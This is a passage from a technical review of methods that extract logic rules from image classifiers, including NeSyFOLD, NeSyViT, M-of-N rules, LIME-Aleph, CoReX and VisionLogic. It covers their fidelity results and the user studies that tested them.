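With the new loss, the programs were 87% accurate on average, compared with 78% for Elite BackProp and 90% for the networks. On the first four sets, the programs were one percentage point more accurate than the networks.

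Assigning filters to classes at random worked best. Choosing the filters that already responded most to a class gave an average accuracy of 86% and longer programs. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that filters trained for ordinary classification may not be the best ones for this loss. Subtracting the threshold was essential, because the sigmoid of a norm is never below 0.5 and filters otherwise can't switch off properly. Without the subtraction, average accuracy fell to 61%.

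### What a very short program leaves out

The program for traffic signs has 43 conditions for 43 classes, an average of one per class. A rule such as "stop sign if filter 12 is active" is easy to read, but it explains little if filter 12 is a stop sign detector. The reasons for the classification are then inside the filter, and the program doesn't show them.

The 2025 loss encourages this because its targets depend only on the image's class. In one of the other training strategies, Padalkar and colleagues used the new loss alone, without the ordinary classification loss. The networks' final layers were only 26% accurate on average, but programs built from the filters reached 79% with an average of 14 conditions, because the filters had learned the classes from their targets.

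The filters can still be interpreted. The researchers looked at the images that most activated the main filter for each of three rooms and found that the bathroom filter responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filter to beds, and the kitchen filter to stoves and cabinets. But a reader learns this from the pictures, not from the rules. The programs also describe networks that the researchers trained for the purpose, so unlike ERIC, they can't explain a network already in use.

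### The extension to vision transformers

Vision transformers have no filters that respond to local patterns the way those in convolutional networks do. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) therefore built NeSyViT, a system that replaces the transformer's final layer with 128 new neurons and learns rules from them. They trained the model with three losses. The first makes the neurons respond alike to images of the same class and differently to images of other classes, the second pushes each response towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most neurons inactive.

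Its programs averaged about 12 conditions and 98% accuracy, compared with 93% accuracy for an ordinary vision transformer. For the ten kinds of room, the programs reached 94% and the transformer 76%. But the ordinary transformer was trained without the new losses, so the gain may come from the training and not from the rules. Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity, since their program replaces the classifier instead of imitating it.

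For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules with one condition each were 99% accurate:

- if "bed1", then bedroom
- if not "water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1", then bathroom
- if "refrigerator2", then kitchen

The second rule makes sense only after the first has failed, and even then its only evidence for a bathroom is the absence of kitchen equipment. The rules would probably misclassify a picture of a beach as a bathroom. The neurons' names are also doubtful. Padalkar and Gupta found that the neuron for beds responded consistently to beds, while the other two responded to mixtures of features. They explain that neurons in vision transformers often respond to several regions and concepts at once, which makes them hard to label with a naming method designed for CNN filters.

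### M-of-N rules and the problem of hidden layers

All the programs with good fidelity start from layers close to the network's output. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and Garcez, 2020) tested whether rules can also describe earlier layers and found that they often can't.

They used M-of-N rules, which are true if at least *M* of *N* literals are true. For example, "2 of {*X*₁, *X*₂, ¬*X*₃}" is equivalent to

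(*X*₁ ∧ *X*₂) ∨ (*X*₁ ∧ ¬*X*₃) ∨ (*X*₂ ∧ ¬*X*₃)

M-of-N rules suit neural networks because a neuron also adds up evidence and activates when the total is high enough. Such a rule is in effect a neuron whose inputs all have the same weight.

Odense and Garcez measured a rule's complexity by its length when written out with "and" and "or". There are C(*N*, *M*) ways to choose *M* literals out of *N*, and each gives a conjunction of *M* literals, so the length is *M* × C(*N*, *M*). The example above has a length of 2 × 3 = 6. They take the logarithm of the length and divide it by the logarithm of the greatest possible length, which gives a complexity *C* between 0 and 1. The error *E* is the share of inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. The best rule is the one with the lowest value of

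*L* = *E* + β*C*

where β determines how much accuracy one is willing to give up for a simpler rule.

For one neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the researchers found three rules. The neuron has 25 inputs, from which the complexities follow. (The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its other results suggest that these are fractions, so the table treats them as such.)

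| Rule | Error | Complexity | *L* for β = 0.01 | *L* for β = 0.1 | *L* for β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | **0.030** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.044 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.130 | **0.130** |

As β rises, the best rule changes from 5 of 13 to 3 of 4 and then to a single literal. The 5-of-13 rule would contain 1,287 conjunctions if written out in full.

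To find these rules, the method sorts a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and considers only rules that use the first *N* inputs. This makes the search fast but can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated. On small networks, the rules were only slightly less accurate than those from CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal rules of another kind. The shortcut is therefore probably not the main reason for the poor results on hidden layers.

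In three CNNs trained on faces, handwritten digits and clothing, simple rules matched between 98.7% and 99.9% of the outputs of the softmax layer, which produces the class scores. Some rules used only three of the layer's 128 inputs. In the hidden layers of the networks for digits, Odense and Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. The fully connected layer just before the softmax layer was the hardest to describe in two of the three networks they compared. Many of its inputs each seemed too unimportant to include in a rule, but together they had a considerable effect. In the third network, whose earlier layers had learned to reconstruct images before the classifier was trained, even the softmax layer had no accurate rules.

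Odense and Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic. They gave each layer's rules the network's real values as inputs, which favored the rules because errors could not build up from layer to layer.

### How far whole filters answer the objection

ERIC and NeSyFOLD avoid part of this problem by treating a whole filter as one literal. A feature map in the clothing network contains 784 neurons, one for each position in the image, and Odense and Garcez described only the most informative of them. Even that neuron carried very little information about the network's output, as expected, since a sleeve or a collar can appear elsewhere in the picture. The norm of the whole feature map registers a feature wherever it appears, so it is much more useful as a condition in a rule about the class.

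But these systems avoid the hidden layers more than they explain them. Their best programs map the last convolutional layer directly to the class, with no rules for the fully connected layers in between, which Odense and Garcez found so difficult. The programs also don't explain what makes a filter active. When Townsend and colleagues did extract rules from several convolutional layers, they ran into the difficulties that Odense and Garcez would predict.

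Using whole filters also doesn't solve the underlying problem that an ordinary network spreads its evidence over many units, which is probably why fidelity was so low for ten kinds of room. Elite BackProp and the 2025 loss improved fidelity by making the network concentrate its evidence in fewer units. That is practical for someone who can retrain the network, but the problem remains for networks trained in the usual way. Ngan and colleagues object that the search for M-of-N rules can become inefficient in large networks.

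Binary neural networks, in which every neuron outputs one of two values, allow a more exact approach. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (2021) describes rules that move across an image as a filter does. Each rule is a disjunction of conjunctions about the pixels in a small window, for example "the sixth and eighth pixels are on, or the ninth is". Its length depends on the size of the window, not the image. Each conjunction can be drawn as a small picture, with white for pixels that must be on, black for those that must be off and grey for those that don't matter. Rules learned layer by layer matched the network better than rules learned only from its inputs and outputs. The method requires a binary network and black-and-white input, and it is meant for checking and visualising what a network has learned, not for explaining individual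 classifications.

### Program size instead of user tests

None of the papers on ERIC, Elite BackProp, NeSyFOLD, the 2025 loss or NeSyViT reports an experiment in which people used the programs. The researchers measured comprehensibility by counting conditions, rules or different filters. Townsend and colleagues reason that larger programs take longer to read and understand. Kasioumis and colleagues note that interpretability has no agreed measure and that others have proposed size. The papers on NeSyFOLD and its extensions cite 2019 experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret, but those experiments did not involve programs extracted from CNNs. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that people's understanding falls dramatically as the number of predicates increases.

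Most people would probably find a program with 12 conditions easier to understand than one with 120. Size is a poorer guide when the programs differ in other ways. Both "water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1" and "bed1" count as one condition. Size also doesn't reflect the work of keeping track of earlier rules in an ordered list, or whether the filters are named correctly.

The paper on convolutional rules also questions whether shorter rules are better. It cites research showing that short rules often distinguish one class from another without describing the class itself. "Not a kitchen and no bed" is enough to identify a bathroom among three rooms, but a longer rule that mentioned a sink, a toilet and tiles might help people understand more of what the network has learned.

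To predict the network's answer from one of these programs, a person would also have to decide which filters are active. The computer gets this from the feature maps, but a person looking at a photograph has only the filters' names to go by. If the photograph shows a street with two small trees, the person would have to guess whether the "trees" filter's response exceeds its threshold. A wrong guess could lead to the wrong class even if the program matched the network perfectly.

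## Rules about how parts are arranged in space

The conditions in an ERIC or NeSyFOLD program record only whether a filter is active, which is not enough to distinguish two classes with the same parts. A teapot and a vase can both have a handle and a spout, so the rule "handle ∧ spout → teapot" would misclassify some vases as teapots. They may differ in where the spout is relative to the handle. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with buildings, in which three windows side by side suggest a house, while three windows on top of each other suggest a tower.

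Rules about arrangement are easiest to write in first-order logic, where variables stand for objects and predicates describe relations between them. A rule can mention "a window B above a window C" without a separate condition for every possible pair of windows.

### Learning a rule from examples

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns such rules from positive examples, negative examples and background facts about both. It looks for rules that cover the positive examples, meaning that they are true of them, but do not cover the negative ones. Suppose there are five pictures:

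| Picture | Class | Parts | Position of the spout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | teapot | handle, spout, flowers | right of the handle |
| 2 | teapot | handle, spout | right of the handle |
| 3 | teapot | handle, spout, flowers | left of the handle |
| 4 | vase | handle, spout, flowers | above the handle |
| 5 | vase | handle, spout | above the handle |

The background facts for picture 1 are:

```
contains(picture1, p1).   isa(p1, handle).
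contains(picture1, p2).   isa(p2, spout).
contains(picture1, p3).   isa(p3, flowers).
right_of(p2, p1).
```

Aleph, a widely used ILP program, picks one positive example and builds the most specific rule that is true of it. For picture 1, this rule contains all seven facts, with variables in place of the names. Aleph then searches for a more general rule that keeps only some of the conditions:

- "contains flowers" covers two teapots and one vase
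- "contains a handle and a spout" covers three teapots and two vases
- "contains a handle and a spout to the right of it" covers two teapots and no vases

The last is the best of these:

```
teapot(A) :- contains(A, B), isa(B, handle),
             contains(A, C), isa(C, spout),
             right_of(C, B).
```

Here A stands for any picture, and B and C stand for any parts in it. Aleph removes pictures 1 and 2 from its list, starts again with picture 3 and learns a second rule with "left_of". If it finds no general rule for an example, it adds the example itself to the result, which can therefore account for every positive example.

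### Swapping blocks to test a relation

To explain a CNN this way, a system needs facts about the parts of an image and examples of what the network accepts and rejects. Rabold's group at the University of Bamberg obtained both by combining Aleph with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a method for finding the image regions that matter to a prediction. LIME covers random combinations of regions, records the classifier's output *f*(*z*) for each altered image *z*, and fits a weighted sum *g* that minimises

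Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *z*′ lists which regions are visible and π(*z*) gives more weight to images close to the original. The regions with the highest weights in *g* are the most important.

LIME shows which regions matter but not whether their arrangement does. LIME-Aleph therefore continues as follows:

1. It takes the *k* most important regions and records their colours and the relations between them, using six relations: left of, right of, above, below, directly on and directly under.
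2. For each relation, it swaps the two regions in the image and runs the CNN again.
3. If the CNN's confidence in the class is still at least 0.8, the new arrangement is a positive example. Otherwise, it is a negative one.
4. Aleph learns a rule from these examples.

Rabold and colleagues tested this on small artificial images of coloured squares on a red background. They trained one CNN to detect whether a green square was to the left of a blue one, which it did with 93.5% accuracy. For one image, the swaps produced three positive and four negative examples, from which Aleph learned a single rule that a green square must be left of a blue square. This was the rule the researchers had used to create the images.

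Towers were harder. A tower had a blue square at the bottom with a cyan and a green square stacked on it in either order. The CNN was 98.7% accurate, but with *k* = 3, LIME-Aleph found only that the cyan square must be on top of another square. Three colours can be stacked in six ways, and this rule accepts four of them, although only two are towers. With *k* = 4, the rule required cyan to be somewhere above blue, which still accepts three of the six. The researchers acknowledge that both rules are too general. Anyone relying on them would expect the CNN to accept some stacks with a green base.

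This method has the great advantage of testing each relation on the CNN itself. If swapping two squares changes the output, their positions must matter. But the method needs regions that can be swapped cleanly, like squares on a grid. Swapping the spout and handle in a photograph of a teapot would leave holes and cut edges, which could also affect the CNN's output. Rabold's group described an evaluation with people as the next step, but the 2019 paper does not include one.

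In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) instead trained small detectors on the CNN's internal responses to locate concepts such as eyes, noses and mouths, then gave the positions to Aleph. The resulting rules described the CNN's behaviour over many images rather than just one. However, someone had to choose the concepts in advance, so the method could not find parts that nobody had thought of.

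### Tracing relevance to single filters

CoReX (concept- and relation-based explainer) avoids this restriction by using the CNN's own filters as concepts. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) locate these concepts with concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

LRP starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit passes its share to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

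*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* in the later layer, *a*ᵢ is the response of unit *i* in the earlier one, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The sum over *k* includes all the units that feed *j*. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance values of all the pixels add up to the class score.

In the toy network from the first section, the score for "post" was 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.75. LRP gives filter A a relevance of 2.25 and filter B a relevance of −1.5. An ordinary heatmap combines the two. CRP sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero before continuing backwards through the network, which produces a separate heatmap for each filter. The map for A marks the left edge of the bright block as evidence for "post", and the map for B marks the block's lower edge as evidence against it.

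CoReX turns these maps into rules in five steps:

1. It computes the relevance of each filter in the last convolutional layer and discards filters below a threshold.
2. It draws a polygon around the region that each remaining filter's map marks.
3. It compares the polygons using about two dozen relations. These include left, right, above and below, eight compass directions, overlap, containment and closeness.
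4. It writes each relation as a fact and notes whether the relevance of each filter was positive or negative.
5. Aleph learns rules that separate the images the CNN assigned to one class from those it assigned to the other.

The examples carry the CNN's answers instead of the true labels, so the rules are a surrogate for the CNN. With names for the filters, one rule is

```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
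```

Under this rule, picture A is a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle and both have positive relevance. As in the example with five pictures, the rule does not cover teapots with the spout to the left of the handle. VRX stores only coordinates, not relations that a person can read.

### Fidelity and the masking test

Finzel and colleagues chose pairs of classes that were likely to share parts. The Picasso collection contains faces with the eyes, nose and mouth either in their normal places or mixed up. The others contain photographs of women and men, teapots and vases, and cancerous and healthy colon tissue. They used a ResNet50 CNN for the tissue and VGG16 networks for the rest.

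The researchers measured fidelity and also tested whether the CNN needed the filters in the rules. They first masked only the irrelevant filters, those below the relevance threshold, by setting them to zero. Then they also masked the filters that appeared in the rules. The table gives the CNN's F1 score in each case. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the CNN finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

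| Images | Filters in the rules | Fidelity | F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 without irrelevant and rule filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or mixed-up faces, training | 44 | 98.6% | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Normal or mixed-up faces, test | 31 | 99.8% | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women or men, training | 10 | 100% | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women or men, test | 10 | 99.8% | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training | 10 | 99.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
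| Cancerous or healthy tissue, training | 6 | 100% | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue, test | 7 | 99.8% | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The fidelity is far higher than that of most logic programs built from filters, but the figures are not directly comparable. All of these tasks have only two classes. More importantly, the fidelity figures appear to come from the same images as the rules. The "test" images were new to the CNN, but CoReX learned a separate set of rules from them. Aleph keeps adding rules until it has accounted for every positive example, so high fidelity on those images is almost guaranteed and doesn't show that the rules would match the CNN on new ones.

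A person could describe a normal face in one sentence, but the broadest rule from the training images covered only 44 of the 257 pictures that the CNN had classified as normal. For teapots, the broadest rule covered 97 of 161.

The masking test gave mixed results. Without the filters in the rules, the CNN could no longer recognise normal faces reliably. Its F1 score of 0.669 on the test images is about what it would get by calling every picture a normal face. But masking made no difference for teapots and vases, and practically none for tissue, so the CNN didn't need the filters used in the rules to explain its decisions about these images. Finzel and colleagues say that the results support their hypothesis, though not perfectly. Masking the same number of randomly chosen relevant filters for comparison, as Kwon and colleagues did for their circuits, would have made the drops easier to interpret.

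Masking also tests only the filters, not the relations between them. If removing the filters for spouts and handles lowers the score, the CNN may need both parts regardless of which is on the right. Only the Picasso faces give good evidence that arrangement matters, because both classes have the same parts and the CNN must have used their arrangement to separate them. Testing whether arrangement matters in the photographs would require moving the parts, as LIME-Aleph did with its squares.

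### Re-examining doubtful classifications

The rules can also help people find unusual images. Finzel and colleagues group images by the combination of rules that covers them, then inspect the small groups and the images that no rule covers. One such image showed a man whom the CNN had classified as a woman. Another showed a teapot that the CNN had classified correctly. The best teapot rule did not cover it because the filter for spouts was not among the most relevant for that image. CoReX can explain in words why a rule does not cover an image by listing the conditions that the image does not meet.

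In one small group, the rule depended on an artefact at the border of the image. The researchers added a constraint against this concept and ran Aleph again. The new rules covered every image the old ones had except one outlier with the artefact. This could help a developer decide which classifications to check. But the constraint changed only the surrogate, and the CNN still classified the outlier as before. Changing the CNN's behaviour would require retraining the network or masking the filter, which affects every image.

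### Asking four bird experts

Finzel and colleagues recruited four people with experience of birds to find out whether relations make explanations more useful. Three had training in identifying species or experience in birding and bird counts, and the fourth was a professional bird photographer. Two other bird experts and a biologist had helped prepare the material.

The CNN had to separate one pair of species from another in each of two bird families. It distinguished Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows, and Brewer's and rusty blackbirds from red-winged and tricolored blackbirds. Its F1 scores on test images were between 0.92 and 0.97.

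After a short training session, each expert independently rated 64 explanations, 32 for each family. The explanations were of four kinds, which the experts ranked against each other by how useful they were for telling the birds apart, from 4 for the most useful to 1 for the least:

- a visual explanation, consisting of heatmaps of the concepts
- a verbal explanation, which translated a rule into a German sentence using a template
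- a combined explanation with both
- an official description of the species

The experts ranked the combined explanations above the heatmaps or sentences alone. They also ranked the official descriptions highly. The paper shows the ranks in a chart but reports no significance test. Finzel (2025) later acknowledged in *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* that people may still find experts' descriptions more useful than CoReX's explanations.

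The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the experts agreed. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. It was 0.70 for the sparrows, 0.18 for the blackbirds and 0.44 overall. On the paper's scale, 0.70 is moderate agreement and anything below 0.67 is low. The preference for combined explanations is therefore fairly reliable for sparrows, but the experts disagreed widely about blackbirds.

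The experts ranked the official descriptions highly, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about understanding the CNN. These descriptions contain no information about the network, so the experts must have been judging at least partly how well each item described the birds. A combined explanation could rank highly for the same reason, even if the CNN used something else. It also contains everything in the other two explanations, so it would be surprising if experts had found it less useful. The test measured only preference, and nobody had to predict the CNN's answers.

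### Names and relations that people supply

The experts read sentences about parts of birds, but CoReX produces rules such as "teapot if concept 30 is right of concept 9". A person has to name each concept by looking at the images in which its filter was most relevant and finding what they have in common. CRP assumes that each filter stands for one concept, which is not true of polysemantic filters. Finzel adds that several filters may represent the same concept and that some may represent nothing a person could name.

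Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, used GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, to name the filters. They asked 21 volunteers to rate its names for the five most relevant filters in each of eight ImageNet photographs. The volunteers agreed that the name described a pattern in the example images in 94% of ratings for the most relevant filter and 70% to 77% for the other four. They agreed that the name fitted the highlighted part of the photograph itself in 85% of ratings for the most relevant filter and 52% to 58% for the others.

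One filter was named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", but in a photograph of a cheeseburger it responded to the French fries. Kůr and colleagues have the language model explain such mismatches for each photograph, but a general rule has to use the same name for a filter in every photograph. Spatial rules are especially vulnerable to wrong names because each relation needs two correct ones. If each name fits 75% of the time, independently of the other, both fit about 56% of the time.

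People also supply the relations. CoReX has no relation for two different parts lying on opposite sides of a third, so it needs separate rules for teapots that point left and right. Someone could add one, but a longer list increases the number of possible facts. In the teapot experiment, 498 filters passed the relevance threshold. With two dozen relations, there are about six million possible facts of the form "filter 30 is right of filter 9". Because there are only 331 pictures to learn from, some of these facts will separate many of the pictures by chance.

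Very different rule sets can fit the same CNN. On the teapots, Aleph's rules used 10 filters and matched the CNN on 99.7% of the images. Rules from Popper, a newer ILP program, matched it on 100%, using three filters under some search settings and 370 under others. Finzel and colleagues point out that handles, spouts and lids appeared in the rules from both programs, which suggests some robustness. But fidelity alone can't show which of the three rule sets is closest to how the CNN classifies images. Popper's fidelity was lower on the Picasso faces, at 85% to 89%.

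CoReX has appeared as a preprint, first titled *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept*. The University of Bamberg's page on Bettina Finzel lists a master's thesis, finished in May 2025, that extends CoReX with probabilistic logic. Probabilities could suit relations that usually hold but have exceptions. Finzel warns that ILP may not scale to the amounts of data used in deep learning, except where a network has been adapted to a small task such as choosing between two classes.

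Other recent work learns logical descriptions from images, but not yet spatial ones. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses concept induction, but its expressions relate an image to its features and do not relate the parts of an image to each other. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) automatically groups similar image representations and learns first-order rules about the groups, so it does not need labelled parts. It leaves rules with spatial information to future work.

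## Rules and scorecards tested by asking people to predict the model

The user studies of two recent systems, VisionLogic and AtomEx, go beyond CoReX's preference test by asking people to predict the model's output (forward simulation). VisionLogic explains both CNNs and vision transformers, while AtomEx explains transformers.

### Choosing features that reproduce the answer

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) starts from the last layer of a trained network, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. In ResNet-50, each feature is the average of one of the 2,048 final feature maps, so it belongs to one filter.

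For a given image, VisionLogic multiplies each feature by its weight for the predicted class and ranks the features by the result. It then adds them one at a time to the scores of all the classes, and stops as soon as the predicted class has the highest score. Suppose a network with three features classifies a photograph as a fox. The table gives invented contributions:

| Feature | Fox | Squirrel | Church |
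|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed shapes | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Bushy tail | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Red fur | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

With pointed shapes alone, "church" scores 3.6 and "fox" scores 3.0. Adding the tail raises "fox" to 4.5, ahead of "church" at 2.1 and "squirrel" at 1.6, so VisionLogic stops and lists these two features.

This is the shortest sufficient list that follows the ranking, but a smaller set that doesn't follow it can also be enough. Here the tail alone would have been enough, with 1.5 for "fox" and 1.2 for "squirrel". The listed features may also be unnecessary. Without either of them, the fur would still put "fox" ahead by 0.5 to 0.4. The list is one sufficient set of features, like a root of a structured attention graph, but without the guarantee that every member is needed.

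The lists are usually very short. Across the ImageNet images, the median length was one feature for ResNet-50, three for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, four for the CNN ConvNeXt and seven for the transformer Swin-T. For at least half of the images, a single feature out of 2,048 was enough to reproduce ResNet-50's answer. But the list reproduces only the winning class, not its lead over the other classes. Like the very short logic programs for traffic signs, a list with one entry explains little by itself.

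### A threshold for each class

VisionLogic next turns each feature into a predicate, a statement that the feature is active. The threshold for a class is the feature's lowest value among the training images of that class for which VisionLogic selected the feature. If it selected "pointed shapes" for three foxes with values of 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4, the predicate is true for any fox with a value of at least 1.4. Some networks also produce negative features, whose predicates are true at or below the highest selected value.

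ERIC gives each filter one threshold for all images. VisionLogic gives each feature a separate threshold for each class, because a polysemantic feature may represent different things in different classes. Geng and colleagues found a feature in ResNet-50 that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular.

A threshold based on the lowest value depends on a single image. One unusual fox with a value of 0.3 would make the predicate true for many foxes whose classification hardly involved the feature. This is probably one reason predicates are often active without being important. In one class, a predicate for ViT-B/16 was active in 78.1% of the training images, but VisionLogic selected its feature in only 10.0%.

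An earlier version of the paper also combined the predicates into rules for whole classes, as ERIC and NeSyFOLD do with binarised filters. The rules for ResNet-50 covered 83.5% of the ImageNet validation images and matched the network on 75.4% of those, or 63% of all the images. The rules for the other three networks matched on 70% to 72% of all the images. That is respectable for 1,000 classes, but the rules still fail to reproduce the network's answer on about a third of the images. The revised version omits these rules and uses the predicates only to describe features that VisionLogic has already selected.

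### Blurring a region to switch off a predicate

To find out what a feature responds to in a particular image, VisionLogic looks for a region that the feature depends on:

1. It makes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the feature instead of the class.
2. It draws boxes around the areas where the heatmap reaches at least 60% of its maximum.
3. It blurs the contents of the boxes and runs the network again.
4. If the predicate is now false, it accepts the boxes. Otherwise, it lowers the 60% by five points and tries again, stopping at 10%.
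5. If no boxes pass, it repeats the search with Score-CAM, which weights the feature maps by testing masked copies of the image instead of using gradients.

Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 images per network. The search found a region for 274 of 276 predicates in ViT-B/16 and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50. The accepted boxes covered a median of 24.0% of the image for ViT-B/16 and 46.3% for ResNet-50. A box around nearly half of a photograph doesn't tell a person much about what the feature detects. Randomly placed rectangles of about the same size also switched off 105 of the 129 ResNet-50 predicates, so the heatmap's guidance accounts for only a small part of the success rate, although it did produce smaller boxes.

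### What the blur test says about causes

A region passes the test only if changing it changes the feature. This is better evidence than a heatmap or a frequently recurring image segment, because neither involves checking what happens when the region changes. For example, ACE can find jerseys in basketball photographs without establishing which feature depends on them.

But the test records only whether the feature crosses its threshold, not how far it falls. Suppose the threshold for "pointed shapes" is 1.4, and blurring a patch of grass lowers the feature's value by 0.2 in two photographs. In the first, the value falls from 1.5 to 1.3 and the predicate becomes false, so VisionLogic accepts the grass as the relevant region. In the second, the value falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and the predicate stays true, so VisionLogic rejects the grass even though the blur lowered the value by the same amount.

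The test also doesn't require the predicted class to change. An experiment links the region to the feature, and the network's own weights link the feature to the class score, but neither shows that the network would have predicted a different class without the region. In the example with three features, blurring the ears and the tail could switch off both predicates while the network still predicted "fox". Reading the boxes as showing that the network predicted "fox" because of the ears would go further than the test does.

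The test also can't always show which part of an object a predicate responds to. For some predicates, masking any one part of a church or a squirrel had no effect, and only masking the whole object switched them off. These predicates may respond to the overall shape, or to several parts that can substitute for each other.

Finally, the result depends on the blur. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that blurring preserves coarse structure and can create artefacts at the edges of the boxes, much as black patches create new edges. A smooth area of snow looks almost the same when blurred, so the test could fail to detect it even if the network relies on it. Repeating the test with a different replacement, such as pixels from another photograph, would show which regions' results depend on the blur.

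### The Utility score

To measure whether the boxes helped people, the VisionLogic study borrowed a design from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Its main measure is the Utility score, which compares how well people predict a model after training with and without explanations:

Utility = (accuracy after training with explanations)/(accuracy after training without them)

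Accuracy here means agreement with the model. If people trained with explanations correctly predict 75% of its answers and people trained without them predict 60%, the score is 1.25. A score below 1 means the explanations made people's predictions less accurate. The overall score combines several rounds of training and testing.

During training, participants see photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They are then tested on new photographs without answers or explanations. Colin and colleagues hide the explanations during the test because an explanation that merely gave away the model's answer would otherwise get a perfect score. Participants can look back at the training examples, so the test depends less on memory. Each person sees only one kind of explanation. A control group sees heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case people pay more attention when there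 is something extra to look at.

The original study tested six kinds of heatmap on three tasks with 1,150 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The network was wrong on half of the examples, so people who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would do badly. Grad-CAM had a Utility score of 1.34. The second task used leaves from two plant families, and the best heatmaps scored 1.13. In the third, a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no heatmap improved people's predictions.

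Standard measures of how faithfully heatmaps reflected the network did not predict which heatmaps would be useful. Heatmaps were least useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that highlighting an ear, for example, doesn't help much if both classes have ears and the heatmap doesn't show what the network detected there.

### CRAFT and its first user study

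Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried to supply this missing information. CRAFT cuts images of a class into crops and runs them through the network. Like TreeICE, it then finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation:

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ

Each row of *A* contains the network's responses to one crop, each column of *W* describes a concept, and *U* records how much of each concept a crop contains. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into more specific ones.

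CRAFT estimates a concept's importance by randomly varying the amounts of all the concepts and calculating how much of the variation in the class score is due to that concept, including its interactions with the others. Users see example crops for each concept and a heatmap of where it occurs in the image. When a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people shovelling.

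Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks and compared it with the earlier results for heatmaps. CRAFT scored 1.53 on huskies and wolves, ahead of Grad-CAM at 1.34 and ACE at 1.15. On leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15 and ACE 1.05. On foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87 and ACE 0.78, both worse than no explanation.

### VisionLogic's test with 465 people

Geng and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, another online platform, and analysed the answers of 465 people who passed the screening. They kept the huskies and wolves and the two foxes but replaced the leaves, which were no longer available, with otters and beavers. The three sessions had 5, 10 and 15 training images, and each ended with a test on seven photographs. The last photograph in each test came from the training images, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong.

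The first row of the table gives the average accuracy without explanations over the three sessions. The others give Utility scores.

| Group | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (accuracy) | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Control | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

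VisionLogic was significantly better than both ACE and CRAFT in the first two tasks. In the fox task, the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.058), and people did best with no explanation.

VisionLogic helped people predict the model significantly better than no explanation only for huskies and wolves (p = 0.030). On that task, people with VisionLogic improved from 74.8% correct in the first session to 91.0% in the third, while people without explanations went from 65.7% to 70.3%. The paper also describes the score for otters and beavers as significantly higher than 1, but p was 0.156. There was little room for improvement on that task because people without explanations already predicted 89% of the model's answers, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.12. The VisionLogic group also had only 18 people.

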